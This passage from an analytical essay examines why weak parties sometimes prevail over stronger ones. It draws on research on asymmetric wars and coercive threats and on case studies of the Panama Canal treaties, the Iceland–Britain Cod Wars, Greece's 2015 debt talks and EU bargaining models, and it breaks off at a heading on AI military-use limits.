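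The theory explains fewer of the weak side's victories than these percentages suggest, because the two sides rarely used opposite approaches. The figures for each half-century add up to only about 22 such wars out of 170. Weak sides won about 14 of them, but they also won about 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, so most of their victories came in wars the theory predicts they would lose.

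Strategy also explains little of the rise in the weak side's victories. The share of asymmetric wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from about 9% in the nineteenth century to about 19% in the twentieth. At the success rates above, that change would raise the weak side's share of victories by about four percentage points, but the actual rise was more than twenty.

Some of the coding decisions also favour the theory. Arreguín-Toft classified a bombing campaign as barbarism if the strong side accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing worked. This makes ineffective campaigns more likely to fall into the category where he expects the strong side to lose. When several kinds of fighting went on at once, as in Vietnam, he had to judge which kind had decided the war. These judgements affected only a few wars, but a few could matter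 in a set of 22 opposite-approach wars.

The statistical test also leaves out how much each side cared, which is a serious gap because guerrilla warfare demands great commitment. Guerrillas leave their farms and families under enemy control, and civilians who help them risk reprisals. France considered a guerrilla campaign after its army's disaster at Sedan in 1870. It had suitable terrain and a population that might have supported one, but it surrendered when it faced the loss of Paris. If only a highly committed population can sustain guerrilla warfare, some of the apparent effect of strategy is due to commitment.

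### What decided the war in Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft chose the Vietnam War for closer study because it is the strongest case for Mack's argument. He divides the American war into four contests. American bombing failed to break North Vietnam, American troops won the pitched battles, and conventional operations against the guerrillas failed. The Phoenix programme then did the guerrillas great damage by targeting their leaders. The North was quicker to change its approach because it had one force trained for regular battles and another for guerrilla war.

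According to Arreguín-Toft, the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. But the North did not give in, and American troops stayed for another four years. North Vietnam's leaders pulled back some of their forces and waited, confident that American public opinion would eventually make President Nixon withdraw. This looks much like Mack's argument, and Arreguín-Toft accepts that political vulnerability drove the United States out. But he says it could do so only because the war lasted much longer than the public had been led to expect.

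The two explanations are therefore more compatible than the dispute between them implies. An indirect strategy prevents a quick defeat, and the outcome then depends partly on which side is more willing to keep taking losses. North Vietnam needed both commitment and a way to survive.

Mack and Arreguín-Toft disagree about where each side's resolve came from. Mack attributes it to the structure of the conflict. Arreguín-Toft attributes North Vietnam's resolve to nationalism and to anger at the American bombing, which led people who disliked communism to join the resistance. He thinks American leaders cared a great deal about South Vietnam but limited the war because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war.

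Fear of a wider war and indifference to South Vietnam would have looked much the same from outside, because both reduce the effort a state is willing to make. Fear of a wider war raises the cost of fighting (c), while indifference lowers the value of the issue (v), so either increases the ratio c/v. North Vietnam could benefit from either, but only American indifference would show that North Vietnam won because it cared more than the United States did.

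### Aims that depend on compliance

In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), Patricia Sullivan distinguished compliance-dependent aims, which require the target to change its behaviour, from aims that a strong state can achieve by force alone. She found that major powers had failed to achieve their main aim in 39% of their military interventions since 1945.

Suppose a strong state is willing to spend up to 30 either to seize an uninhabited island from its neighbour or to force the neighbour to repeal a law. Seizing the island would cost about 10 whether the neighbour values it at 40 or at 80, because the island's garrison will lose however bravely it fights.

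To get the law repealed, the strong state has to inflict more damage than the neighbour thinks the law is worth. Assume that the strong state loses 1 unit for every 2 units of damage it inflicts. If the neighbour values the law at 40, the strong state has to lose a little over 20 to win, which it can bear. If the neighbour values the law at 80, the strong state would have to lose over 40, and it will give up first. The result changes only because the neighbour is more committed to the law, since its army is the same in both cases.

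A strong state that knew the neighbour valued the law at 80 would not start this war. It starts the war because it believes the figure is 40, and it stops when it has spent 30 without success. Sullivan argues that strong states are more likely to make this mistake when the outcome depends heavily on the target's resolve. It is easier for them to estimate how many tanks an enemy has than how much suffering it will accept.

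This explains why some of the weak side's victories look so surprising. A strong state usually avoids wars it expects to cost too much, so those it loses are often wars whose cost it misjudged. Commitment can also help a weak party without helping it to fight, since the neighbour does not have to defeat the invading army if the army cannot repeal the law.

Many aims require both force and cooperation. A state can seize a city by force, but it needs some cooperation to govern the people who live there. French troops won control of Algiers by methods that included torture, and those methods strengthened resistance among Algerians and opposition in France. Arreguín-Toft concludes that brutality can defeat guerrillas but backfires when the aim is lasting political control. An analyst would record a success if France's aim was to conquer the city, but a failure if it was to rule Algeria.

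A state can also replace an aim that depends on the other side's compliance with one that force can achieve. If the neighbour's government won't repeal the law, the strong state might overthrow it and install another. Resolve may then matter less to whether that government survives, provided the strong state is willing to bear the losses and expense of an invasion. Resolve will matter again if the population refuses to obey the new rulers.

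### Disputes that never become wars

Weak parties that care little about the issue usually give in before fighting starts. This selection effect can hide how much commitment matters, even in a complete and accurate list of wars.

Suppose 100 weak states each face a demand from a strong state. Half care little about the issue and half care a lot. Of those that care little, 45 give in and 5 fight, and 1 of the 5 wins. Of those that care a lot, 10 give in and 40 fight, and 12 of the 40 win.

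| Weak states | Number | Give in | Fight | Win | Win rate in wars | Win rate in all disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care little | 50 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Care a lot | 50 | 10 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 24% |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 | 13 | 29% | 13% |

In the 45 wars, commitment raises the chance of winning from 20% to 30%. Across all the disputes, it raises the chance from 2% to 24%. Much of the benefit of commitment comes from not giving in at the start, so a researcher who studies only the wars would miss it.

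The bias can even make commitment look harmful. Weak states that fight over something they hardly care about probably have some other reason for confidence, such as a powerful ally. If two of those five won because of their allies, the indifferent states would win 40% of their wars, a higher share than the committed states.

Strong states also select themselves out of disputes. A government that knows its weaker neighbour will never comply may not make a demand. The weak state then gets everything it wanted, but its success does not appear in any list of wars or threats. Such lists could therefore be missing the most committed weak states as well as the least committed ones.

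Arreguín-Toft's basic finding holds despite these problems, because weak sides won many wars against much stronger opponents. But their win rate of nearly 30% applies only to disputes that became wars. A weak state deciding whether to reject a demand should not treat that rate as its own chance of success, because it may lack the reasons those states had to fight.

The comparison between strategies is still valid as a description of wars. Both groups contain only states that fought, so the difference between them isn't simply between resisting and giving in. But because of selection, it is risky to conclude that a weak state that gave in would have won with guerrilla warfare. It may have lacked the popular support such a war requires.

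The trend is more doubtful. In the nineteenth century, European powers fought many small wars of conquest against opponents who lost quickly. If later governments started fewer of these easy wars, weak sides would win a larger share of the remaining wars without fighting any better. The rise could also be due to nationalism or better-armed insurgents, both of which Arreguín-Toft mentions as rival explanations. The percentages are consistent with any of these explanations.

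Mack's evidence also has a selection problem. He observes that whenever the insurgents won, the war had deeply divided the stronger country. That shows little unless such divisions were less common when the insurgents lost. He mentions that the Boer War also caused opposition in Britain, yet Britain won. Opposition at home is therefore not enough to produce a withdrawal, though it may make one more likely.

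### Measuring resolve without looking at the result

Mack first derives each side's stakes from which of them could invade the other, which anyone can check before a war. This avoids inferring from a victory that the winner must have cared more. His explanation of why the Soviet Union prevailed in Czechoslovakia, however, relies on that inference. Soviet interests there may well have been stronger than French interests in Algeria, but France once insisted that Algeria was part of France, and in 1954 its interior minister said that the only negotiation was war. Someone reading French and Soviet statements at the time would have struggled to predict which government would give way.

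Sullivan's approach has the advantage that an analyst can often classify a state's aim before the fighting starts. The analyst can then predict that resolve will matter more if the aim requires the target's compliance, even without knowing how resolved the target is. The classification must rest on what the strong state said and planned at the outset, because a government that fails to overthrow its enemy may later claim that it only meant to punish that enemy.

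Arreguín-Toft treats interest and resolve as interchangeable, on the grounds that they always rise and fall together. The survey experiment on promises of restraint gives some reason to doubt this, since people's willingness to resist changed while the islands in dispute stayed the same. An opponent's actions may also make a state more determined. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) note that threats and force often seem to increase a target's resolve, and offer a theory based on reputation and honour.

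If bombing made North Vietnam more resolved, its determination in 1970 is poor evidence of how much it had cared in 1965. The distinction matters because a strong state can't change how much its opponent cared originally, but it may be able to avoid making the opponent more determined. Dafoe and colleagues also consider that some targets may only seem to have been provoked, because observers misjudged their resolve.

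The sacrifices each side made before the outcome was clear would be better evidence of its commitment than its victory, but none of the figures on strategy and outcomes include such a measure.

### Why threats against weak states fail

Researchers can observe disputes closer to their start by studying threats. A compellent threat is a threat to punish a state unless it changes what it is doing, whereas a deterrent threat is a threat to punish it if it starts something. A list of compellent threats can include targets that gave in without a fight, which reduces the selection effect, though it still leaves out demands that nobody made. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser compiled a data set of these threats from 1918 to 2001.

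Strong states issue most of their compellent threats against much weaker ones, and these threats often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that they fail partly because giving in would damage a target's reputation and invite further demands.

A target's concern for its reputation would not by itself make threats fail. Sechser finds that the target would still comply if the challenger understood this concern and asked for less or offered something in return. The soft target refuses any demand above 0.8 when it expects a second dispute. A challenger that knows this demands 0.8 and the target accepts, but one that overlooks the second dispute demands 0.9, and the target's refusal leads to war.

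He argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely. One plausible reason is that a strong state knows its own plans and finds it hard to believe that others fear them. If it intends to stop after one concession, it may see the target's refusal as irrational.

This kind of resistance is again poor evidence of issue commitment. The strong state could reduce it by making a smaller demand, but that would not work if the target were defending something it valued for its own sake.

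Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain instead traces the problem to the stronger state. She argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice that its threats no longer prove it is serious. Because it relies on volunteers, contractors, drones and borrowed money, it can threaten force even when it has little at stake in a dispute. She reports that American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% of the time afterwards.

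Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, doubts both the figures and the explanation. The figures come from only 19 cases, 11 during the Cold War and 8 after it, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. He also questions three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953 the United States supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, but no evidence shows that the threat ever reached Beijing.
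- In 1970 Syrian tanks withdrew from Jordan because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance. The American fleet was there mainly to deter the Soviet Union.
- In 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong to obtain a ceasefire almost identical to one that North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier.

Counting these three cases as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%, about the same as the later rate. Sechser admits that the cases are ambiguous, but their ambiguity still makes it hard to calculate a trend from them.

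He also thinks that force has not become cheap enough. Air strikes cost the United States little, but the long ground wars that might defeat a stubborn opponent are still expensive. In 2011 President Obama said that American ground troops would not go to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi could see the limit of American resolve. A government that works hard to protect its own soldiers and taxpayers from a war may reveal that it doesn't care enough to fight a costly one.

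This is the closest the work on threats comes to Mack's argument. The target can resist because it expects the stronger side to give up first. The target does not need to be unusually committed, as long as it can survive what the stronger side is willing to do.

### When strong states ask for too much

A weak state's commitment also depends on what the strong state wants from it. Suppose a ruler would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid a bombing campaign. He would release prisoners if keeping them was worth 10 to him, but he would not resign if staying in office was worth 90. Someone who saw only his refusal to resign might call him exceptionally resolved, although he would give up just as much to avoid the bombing in either dispute.

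In *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), a study of 23 cases of American coercion, Phil Haun argues that the United States often creates resistance in this way. As Sechser summarises the argument, the United States asks for too much, often demanding a change of regime or valuable parts of a country's homeland. In *From Melos to Baghdad* (2011), Michael Allen and Benjamin Fordham reach a similar conclusion about powerful states in general.

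A strong state may deliberately ask for too much, so these explanations don't necessarily make a case for better diplomacy. In Sechser's bargaining model, the strong state makes the safe demand of 0.7 if it thinks the target is more likely than not to be tough, and otherwise risks asking for 0.9.

If new technology reduces the strong state's losses from war from 0.1 to zero, war is worth 0.6 to it instead of 0.5, so a refusal does it less harm. It will then risk demanding 0.9 as long as the chance that the target is tough is below two-thirds. If that chance is 0.6, the strong state would previously have demanded 0.7 and always succeeded. It now demands 0.9, is refused 60% of the time, and gets an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, slightly more than the earlier 0.7.

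The threats fail more often even though the targets are no more committed than before and the strong state has made no mistake. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that small states win by caring more. A better test would compare threats that carried the same demand and a similar risk to the target, and check whether the targets that had already sacrificed more for the issue were the ones that refused.

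## Case studies of treaties, fishing limits, debt and EU decisions

Most disputes between unequal states do not come close to war. Negotiators leave records of what each side offered and refused, so historians can sometimes see how much a party was giving up before the outcome was known. Habeeb applied his framework of alternatives, control and commitment to such negotiations. In two of his cases, over the Panama Canal and fishing around Iceland, the weaker state got most of what it wanted. Greece also cared a great deal about the outcome of its 2015 debt negotiations, but it lost.

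### The Panama Canal

A 1903 treaty let the United States run the Panama Canal and a ten-mile-wide strip around it "in perpetuity", as if it were the sovereign there. A French engineer with a financial interest in the project signed for Panama. Panamanians wanted the strip back, a date for the Americans to leave and more of the revenue. The United States wanted to keep operating and defending the canal.

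In *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, Habeeb and Zartman begin their account with the riots of January 1964, which broke out when students tried to fly Panama's flag in the Canal Zone. About twenty Panamanians and four American soldiers died. Panama broke off diplomatic relations for three months, and in December President Johnson agreed to negotiate a new treaty.

Without a new treaty, Panama would be left with the old one, which had no end date and paid it about $2 million a year. Panama could not seize the canal, which the United States ran with thousands of troops stationed in the Canal Zone. Panama was extremely weak in both alternatives and control, so the case should be a good test of commitment as a source of bargaining power.

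Evidence of that commitment appeared well before the outcome. In 1967 the two governments drafted treaties that would have ended American control in 1999, or by 2009 if the United States built a second canal, but would have let American bases stay longer. Opposition in Panama was so strong that its president never submitted the drafts for ratification. Omar Torrijos, the officer who took power after a 1968 coup, rejected them. Panama turned down terms much better than those of the 1903 treaty, with no assurance of getting anything more.

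Torrijos then set out to make the old treaty harder for the United States to maintain. In 1973 he brought the UN Security Council to Panama City, where the Americans had to veto a resolution that 13 of the 15 members supported. A year later Secretary of State Henry Kissinger accepted the principle of a fixed end date. Everyone involved also knew that a few saboteurs could close the canal. The United States needed an open canal, which depended partly on how Panamanians behaved. The American military chiefs eventually supported a new treaty because they thought the canal would be easier to defend in a friendly country.

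The 1977 treaties abolished the Canal Zone in 1979 and gave Panama control of the canal at the end of 1999. The United States kept a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality. Panama had reportedly asked for $1 billion at once and $300 million a year, but settled for fixed payments and a share of the tolls that came to a fraction of this. This is roughly the trade to expect when one party values sovereignty more than money and the other has the opposite priorities.

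The US Senate approved the treaties by 68 votes to 32, one more than required, after adding a condition that American troops could reopen the canal by force. Torrijos accepted the condition even though it offended the nationalists whose support he depended on, which shows that Panama's commitment had a limit. He later said that his soldiers would have attacked the canal if the Senate had rejected the treaties.

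The main objection to crediting commitment is that Panamanians had resented the 1903 treaty for sixty years and had won higher payments but no end date. By the 1970s the largest tankers and aircraft carriers no longer fitted through the locks, and the dispute was damaging American relations with the rest of Latin America. The biggest change was that the United States had less to gain by keeping the canal. Because Panama had persisted, it was still making its demand when the American stake fell.

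### Fishing limits around Iceland

In the 1970s Iceland had about 220,000 people and no army, while Britain had 56 million people and one of the world's largest navies. Iceland claimed a wider zone of sea for its own fishing boats three times between 1958 and 1976. Vasquez and Owsiak describe a pattern in which Iceland extended its limits, Britain resisted, both sides escalated and Britain gave way.

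| Dispute | Limit claimed, in nautical miles | Terms reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1961 | 12 | Britain accepted the limit; its boats could fish in parts of the outer six miles for three years |
| 1972–1973 | 50 | Britain did not recognise the limit, but accepted a catch of about 130,000 tonnes a year for two years |
| 1975–1976 | 200 | Up to 24 British trawlers a day for six months, with no rights afterwards |

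Iceland depended on fish, which made up most of its exports. Britain's distant-water fleet mattered a great deal to Hull, Grimsby and a few other ports, but very little to the national economy.

Iceland also had better alternatives than its size suggests. When it extended its fishing limit from three miles to four in 1952, the British trawling industry stopped Icelandic boats from landing their catch in Britain, Iceland's largest export market for fish. According to Atlas Obscura's *How Iceland Beat the British in the Four Cod Wars*, the Soviet Union bought the unsold fish, and the United States, perhaps fearing Soviet influence, then encouraged its allies to buy some too. Iceland did not back down, and the trawler owners had used up their strongest economic sanction before the larger disputes began.

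Neither side could get what it wanted alone. Iceland had only a handful of patrol boats and could not drive off the Royal Navy. But from 1972 its crews used a device that cut the wires of a trawler's net, so the owner lost both the net and the catch. British frigates could keep the patrol boats away only if the trawlers stayed close together, which sometimes kept them from following the fish. Britain could easily have sunk the patrol boats, but no British government was willing to attack an ally over cod.

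British and Icelandic ships collided dozens of times. An Icelandic engineer died in 1973 while repairing damage from one collision. In February 1976, a loose cable badly injured a British trawlerman after a patrol boat cut his vessel's net. Britain also spent more on repairing its frigates, which were designed to hunt submarines, than the fish they were protecting seemed to justify.

CIMSEC's *The Cod Wars and Today* calls the difference in will a critical part of the conflict, but also says that Britain lacked the leverage to answer Icelandic threats. Will and leverage need to be separated because Iceland's most powerful threat had nothing to do with fish. During the 1972–1973 dispute, Iceland threatened to leave NATO and evict American forces from their air base at Keflavik. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency* explains that losing Iceland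 would have made it harder for the alliance to track Soviet submarines coming south from the Arctic. In February 1976, Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. The two countries reached a settlement that June, after Norway and NATO's secretary-general had pressed for one.

This timing suggests that the alliance deserves much of the credit. But leaving NATO would have left Iceland without any defence, so a government seems unlikely to threaten it over something minor. A country that cared less about fish would have had the same air base but not used it as leverage. The threat was also more believable in 1973 because the left-wing coalition then in office had promised in 1971 to remove the American forces. It made that promise because of its views on the Cold War, not fishing.

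Steinsson (2015), in *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?*, puts more weight on domestic politics. As the danger to the alliance grew, British leaders could make larger concessions because they faced weaker domestic constraints than Icelandic leaders did. An Icelandic prime minister who gave way would have faced opposition from almost the whole country. This is close to Schelling's argument about negotiators whose hands are tied, except that nobody had to arrange the constraint, because the voters' commitment to the issue already bound the government.

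Changes in the law of the sea also helped Iceland, though more for some of its claims than for others. In 1960 an international conference came within one vote of adopting a compromise that would have given coastal states control of fishing out to twelve miles, so Britain was resisting a limit that many governments already thought reasonable. The fifty-mile claim had much less support. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that Iceland could not exclude British boats from that area on its own authority. Iceland had promised in 1961 to let the court settle any future disagreement, but it ignored the case. By 1976 a 200-mile limit was becoming the general rule. The United States had just adopted it by law, and Britain and its European partners would claim 200 miles from January 1977.

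The state of the law can explain why Iceland did better in some of the three disputes than in others, but its intense commitment and the air base cannot, since it had both throughout. Iceland's least complete success was the quota of 1973, when the law was least favourable, and it won outright in the two disputes where other countries were coming round to its position. In late 1975 Iceland had offered British boats about 65,000 tonnes a year, while Britain held out for 110,000. Six months later Britain settled for less than Iceland had offered, and it could hardly defend a right to fish within 200 miles of Iceland while preparing to expel foreign boats from its own waters.

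Ecuador and Peru offer a rough comparison. Both had claimed waters out to 200 miles since the early 1950s and seized American tuna boats that fished there without a licence. Neither had an American base as valuable as Keflavik. The US government rejected their claims for decades but reimbursed the boat owners for the fines. Determined coastal states could evidently get paid for their fish without leverage over an alliance, but they did not win recognition of their rights from the stronger side.

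Most likely, commitment kept Iceland in the dispute and made it willing to use the NATO threat, the threat hurried Britain towards a settlement, and the changing law determined how much Britain gave up permanently. Without the air base or the new law, Iceland would probably have won a quota system that it had to defend every few years.

### Greece and its creditors

By January 2015, Greece's economy was about a quarter smaller than in 2008, and more than a quarter of its workers were unemployed. That month, voters elected Syriza, a left-wing party that promised to end the spending cuts attached to the country's rescue loans, reduce the debt and keep the euro. The creditors were mainly the other euro governments, along with the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They wanted Greece to continue the existing programme of budget surpluses, pension cuts and reforms.

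Talks dragged on until late June, when Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest offer. The central bank responded by refusing to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks. The government closed the banks, limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day and missed a payment to the IMF. On 5 July, with the banks still shut, 61% of voters rejected the offer.

The vote was very clear evidence of commitment, recorded before the outcome and while people were already suffering hardship for it. Yet within four days the government had proposed terms close to those the voters had rejected. On 13 July, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted terms that were harsher in several respects. Parliament had to pass tax and pension laws within days, and Greece had to place state assets in a fund meant to raise €50 billion. In return, the creditors agreed in principle to a third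 rescue of up to €86 billion. They refused to cut the face value of the debt and promised only to consider easier repayment later. They lowered the budget surpluses they demanded for the next few years, but by then the economy had deteriorated so much that the old targets were out of reach.

The vote failed as a binding commitment because nothing stopped Tsipras from conceding afterwards. The creditors also knew from opinion polls that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro. The referendum showed how much voters disliked the offer, but not whether they disliked it more than leaving the euro, which was what the creditors needed to know. Leaving would probably have meant bankrupt banks, savings converted into a new and rapidly falling currency, and shortages of imported fuel and medicine. Leaving was Greece's alternative to a deal, but by the July summit its opponents could offer this themselves,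 as ministers had before them a German proposal that Greece might take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years.

Greece's commitment therefore came from need as well as aspiration, while Iceland's came from aspiration alone. Without a deal with Britain, Icelanders faced more collisions at sea and a smaller catch for a while.

Delay also helped Iceland but hurt Greece. While Iceland and Britain argued, Icelandic boats kept fishing and Britain paid to keep frigates at sea. While Greece and its creditors argued, depositors withdrew their money from Greek banks, which could stay open only if the central bank kept lending. Greece needed its creditors' cooperation every day to keep its own position from getting worse, and could do very little to worsen theirs.

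A Greek exit might have done more damage in 2012, when European leaders feared it would spread panic to Spain and Italy. By 2015 they had set up a permanent rescue fund, private banks had sold most of their Greek debt, and the European Central Bank was buying other governments' bonds on a large scale. An exit still worried the creditors, but some of them now thought they could tolerate it.

Greece also had no rival power to back it. Tsipras visited Russia in June, but Russia did not lend him the money he needed. In the 1950s, by contrast, the Soviet Union had bought Iceland's fish. The United States urged both sides to compromise and the IMF said publicly that the debt was unsustainable, but neither could overrule the eurozone governments.

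The creditors also cared about the outcome. Greece produced about 2% of the euro area's output, so the money alone may not have mattered much to them. But Ireland, Portugal and Spain had all gone through rescue programmes, and Spain and Portugal had elections due before the end of the year. Suppose that a concession to Greece would have cost the creditors 30, and that similar concessions to the other three would have cost another 90. A creditor who expected the others to ask would treat a demand for 30 as a demand for 120. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, linked disputes never help the party in the middle, but the link affects only that party's reputation. In the Greek case, the link raised the cost of conceding. Governments that had imposed similar cuts at home also had a political reason to resist, because a Greek success would have made those cuts look unnecessary.

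Britain had also worried about precedents, but less so as the law changed, and by 1976 it wanted the precedent for itself.

### What chosen cases cannot show

The Iceland disputes are famous because a tiny country beat a naval power, and this account includes Greece because it lost. Three cases chosen for their outcomes can show that commitment is sometimes enough and sometimes not, and can suggest why, but they cannot show how often committed weak parties win.

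We also can't use these cases to separate explanations that occur together. Iceland had commitment, an air base, a net-cutting device and a favourable trend in the law, while Greece had only commitment. Any two of Iceland's other three advantages could explain the difference between the two countries. The tuna comparison helps a little, but Ecuador and Peru differed from Iceland in many other ways.

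Another weakness of these case studies is that the analyst already knows the outcome. Greece's determination to keep the euro now looks decisive. If the creditors had given way in July 2015, analysts would probably cite the same referendum as a textbook example of a government strengthening its position by tying its own hands.

In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer use Luxembourg to raise the same problem. Luxembourg largely blocked common European rules on taxing capital but could not stop governments from coordinating their indirect taxes. The country was equally small in both disputes. It may have cared more about the first, had more power there or been luckier, and two cases are not enough to tell which.

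### Concessions when states want different things

European Union negotiations are a useful case because they are frequent, peaceful and well documented, and because they include states as unequal in power as Germany and Luxembourg. *The Effects of Structures and Power on State Bargaining Strategies* (McKibben 2013) compared the strategies that states used in a large set of these talks. Powerful and weak states alike were highly likely to offer concessions when opposing states cared most about different issues, and very unlikely to when they cared most about the same issue, even if other issues were on the table. Economic and military resources explained very little of the difference.

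This fits the two-issue model from earlier and suggests that strong states concede because they get something in return. But McKibben measured how willing states were to concede, not what each gained. More concessions from both sides make agreement easier without necessarily giving the weaker side a larger share of the benefit.

The results also qualify the idea that intensity helps. McKibben finds the fewest concessions when both sides care most about the same issue, so a small state may gain little from caring intensely about its opponent's top priority. Because concessions depend on whether the two sides' priorities differ, an observer needs to know what both sides want. Greece and its creditors both put the terms of the programme first, and neither had much else to trade.

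McKibben finds that alternatives to an agreement also matter. States were more likely to make significant concessions if failure to agree would be damaging for them, whatever their economic power. A weak party can sometimes use this against a strong one. In the 2001 talks on drug patents, McKibben argues, developing countries persuaded the public, including Americans, to see patents as a matter of health instead of fair trade. If the US government had then refused, it would have looked as if it were blocking medicine for the sick. The developing countries had made failure more damaging for the United States without spending much money, as Torrijos did when he brought the Security Council to Panama.

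### Weighting each position by capability and salience

A simple formula combines a party's resources with how much it cares. Arregui Moreno (2006), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process*, describes it as the compromise model. Experts place each party's preferred result on a scale from 0 to 100. The predicted outcome is the average of these positions, with each party counting in proportion to its capability times its salience:

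outcome = sum of (capability × salience × position) ÷ sum of (capability × salience)

Capability is roughly the power a party could use if it tried, and salience is how important the issue is to that party, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives the power the party actually uses. This expresses the distinction between aggregate power and issue power mathematically, but it leaves out alternatives and control.

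Suppose a strong side has a capability of 10 and wants an outcome of 0, while a weak side has a capability of 2 and wants 100. If the strong side's salience is 0.1 and the weak side's is 1, their weights (capability times salience) are 1 and 2. The predicted outcome is the weighted average, 200 ÷ 3, or about 67, so the weak side gets two-thirds of what it wants against an opponent with five times its capability. If the strong side's salience rises to 0.8, its weight becomes 8 and the predicted outcome falls to 200 ÷ 10, or 20.

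| Strong side's salience | Weak side's salience | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 20 |

Doubling the weak side's salience gains it 17 points against an inattentive opponent and 9 against an attentive one. Whether the strong side is attentive changes the result by 39 to 47 points. Salience can't rise above 1, so a weak side that already cares as much as possible can improve its position only by gaining allies or resources, or by waiting until its opponent is busy with something else.

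The political scientist Christopher Achen showed that this weighted average is close to Nash's bargaining solution if everyone regards failure as much worse than any deal under discussion. That assumption is often reasonable for a routine EU law, but it means that the formula has no term for a party's alternative to a deal. An analyst applying the formula to Greece could include the strength of feeling behind the referendum but not the harm Greece would suffer by leaving the euro.

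### How well the model predicted EU decisions

Arregui Moreno tested the formula on proposals that EU institutions discussed between January 1999 and December 2000. Experts who had followed the talks identified the contested issues, placed each government on the scale and rated how much it cared about each issue. He measured capability mainly with a voting index, which counts how often a party's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

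He compared the compromise model with two others. In the exchange model, pairs of governments trade support across issues. In the challenge model, governments try to compel each other to change position. On average, the compromise model missed the real outcome by 23.5 points on the 100-point scale, the exchange model by 25.2 and the challenge model by 28.8. The difference between the compromise and exchange models could be due to chance, but the compromise model was significantly more accurate than the challenge model.

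A fisheries proposal illustrates these errors. The European Commission wanted to restrict subsidies for new fishing boats in two ways. Owners would have to scrap 130 tonnes of old boats for every 100 tonnes of new ones, and a country would get subsidies only if it met its fleet-size targets. Most governments wanted to keep the existing rule, which required scrapping one tonne for each new tonne. They cared more about the scrapping rule than the targets, while the Commission cared more about the targets.

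| Issue | Commission's position | Actual outcome | Compromise model | Exchange model | Challenge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping old boats | 90 | 0 | 36 | 21 | 64 |
| Meeting fleet targets | 100 | 70 | 68 | 86 | 65 |

The governments got exactly what they wanted on scrapping, and the Commission got most of what it wanted on targets. This looks like a trade, and the exchange model's prediction was the closest on scrapping. Britain, a large state that cared a good deal about scrapping and wanted an even stricter rule than the Commission did, got nothing on that issue. The compromise model was almost exactly right on targets but badly wrong on scrapping, because an average can only fall at the end of the scale if everyone holds that position.

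Two-way trades generally do less well than McKibben's results might suggest, partly because they also affect other governments. Arregui Moreno calculated that the trades in the exchange model would have harmed the remaining parties about twice as much as they helped them. When 15 governments are negotiating, those outside a trade therefore have reason to object to it. Two states negotiating alone, like Panama and the United States, don't face this obstacle.

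An error of 23 points is large, and a good part of the model's success has little to do with salience. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén note in *Evidence with insight* that crude predictions, such as the average of everyone's positions, often did better than models based on solid theory. If most decisions are compromises, almost any method that predicts an outcome near the middle will look accurate.

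Schneider, Finke and Bailer came closer to isolating the effect of salience, or how much governments cared about an issue, by adding one factor at a time to Nash's solution. With positions alone, the average error over 162 issues was 21.0 points. Weighting governments by voting power raised it to 25.5. A version that included salience had the lowest error, 19.5, a slight improvement on positions alone. Yet the power-weighted version was exactly right on 36% of the issues and the salience version on only 19%, so voting power probably did settle a good number of decisions.

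Schneider and colleagues say their results show that caring more about an issue makes a government weaker, whereas in the compromise model a government that cares more gets more. They rely on the familiar argument about impatience.

The evidence does not settle whether salience affects outcomes. The salience version's predictions were very close to those based on positions alone, with a correlation of 0.93, so salience changed few of them. A model's lower average error also can't show that each of its assumptions is right. A more direct test would take governments with equal votes on opposite sides of an issue and check whether the outcome was closer to the position of the one that cared more.

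Even that test might give a mixed answer, because the experts' single salience score combines aspiration with need. A government may care a lot about an issue for either reason, but aspiration should help it in the negotiation and need should hurt it.

The scores may also contain a good deal of error. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, simulated 150 issues on which one side made a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, then added random errors to the recorded positions. With a typical error of 8 points on the 100-point scale, a standard statistical test favoured the correct explanation over Nash's solution less than 2% of the time. Averaging cancels out errors, so a model that predicts compromises can look better than the true one. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, accept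 that such errors matter but reject several of Slapin's assumptions as unrealistic. They still find that bargaining models predict best.

EU governments also have a reason to accommodate each other that Iceland and Britain, or Greece and its creditors, largely lacked. Coalitions shift from one law to the next, so a government that gives way to a neighbour with a lot at stake can expect the favour back later. *Evidence with insight* argues that this explains why governments usually seek unanimity even when a majority would be enough. This practice helps a small state that cares intensely about a few things, provided it doesn't ask too often. When Cyprus tried to hold up a decision on membership talks with Turkey in December 2004, Jacques Chirac, the French president, reportedly told its leader, "This is not the way we do business in the EU, mon cher Tassos," and Cyprus gave way.

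The data include only proposals that reached a decision, so they miss any small state that won completely because the Commission withdrew its proposal.

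## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets limits on military use of an AI model

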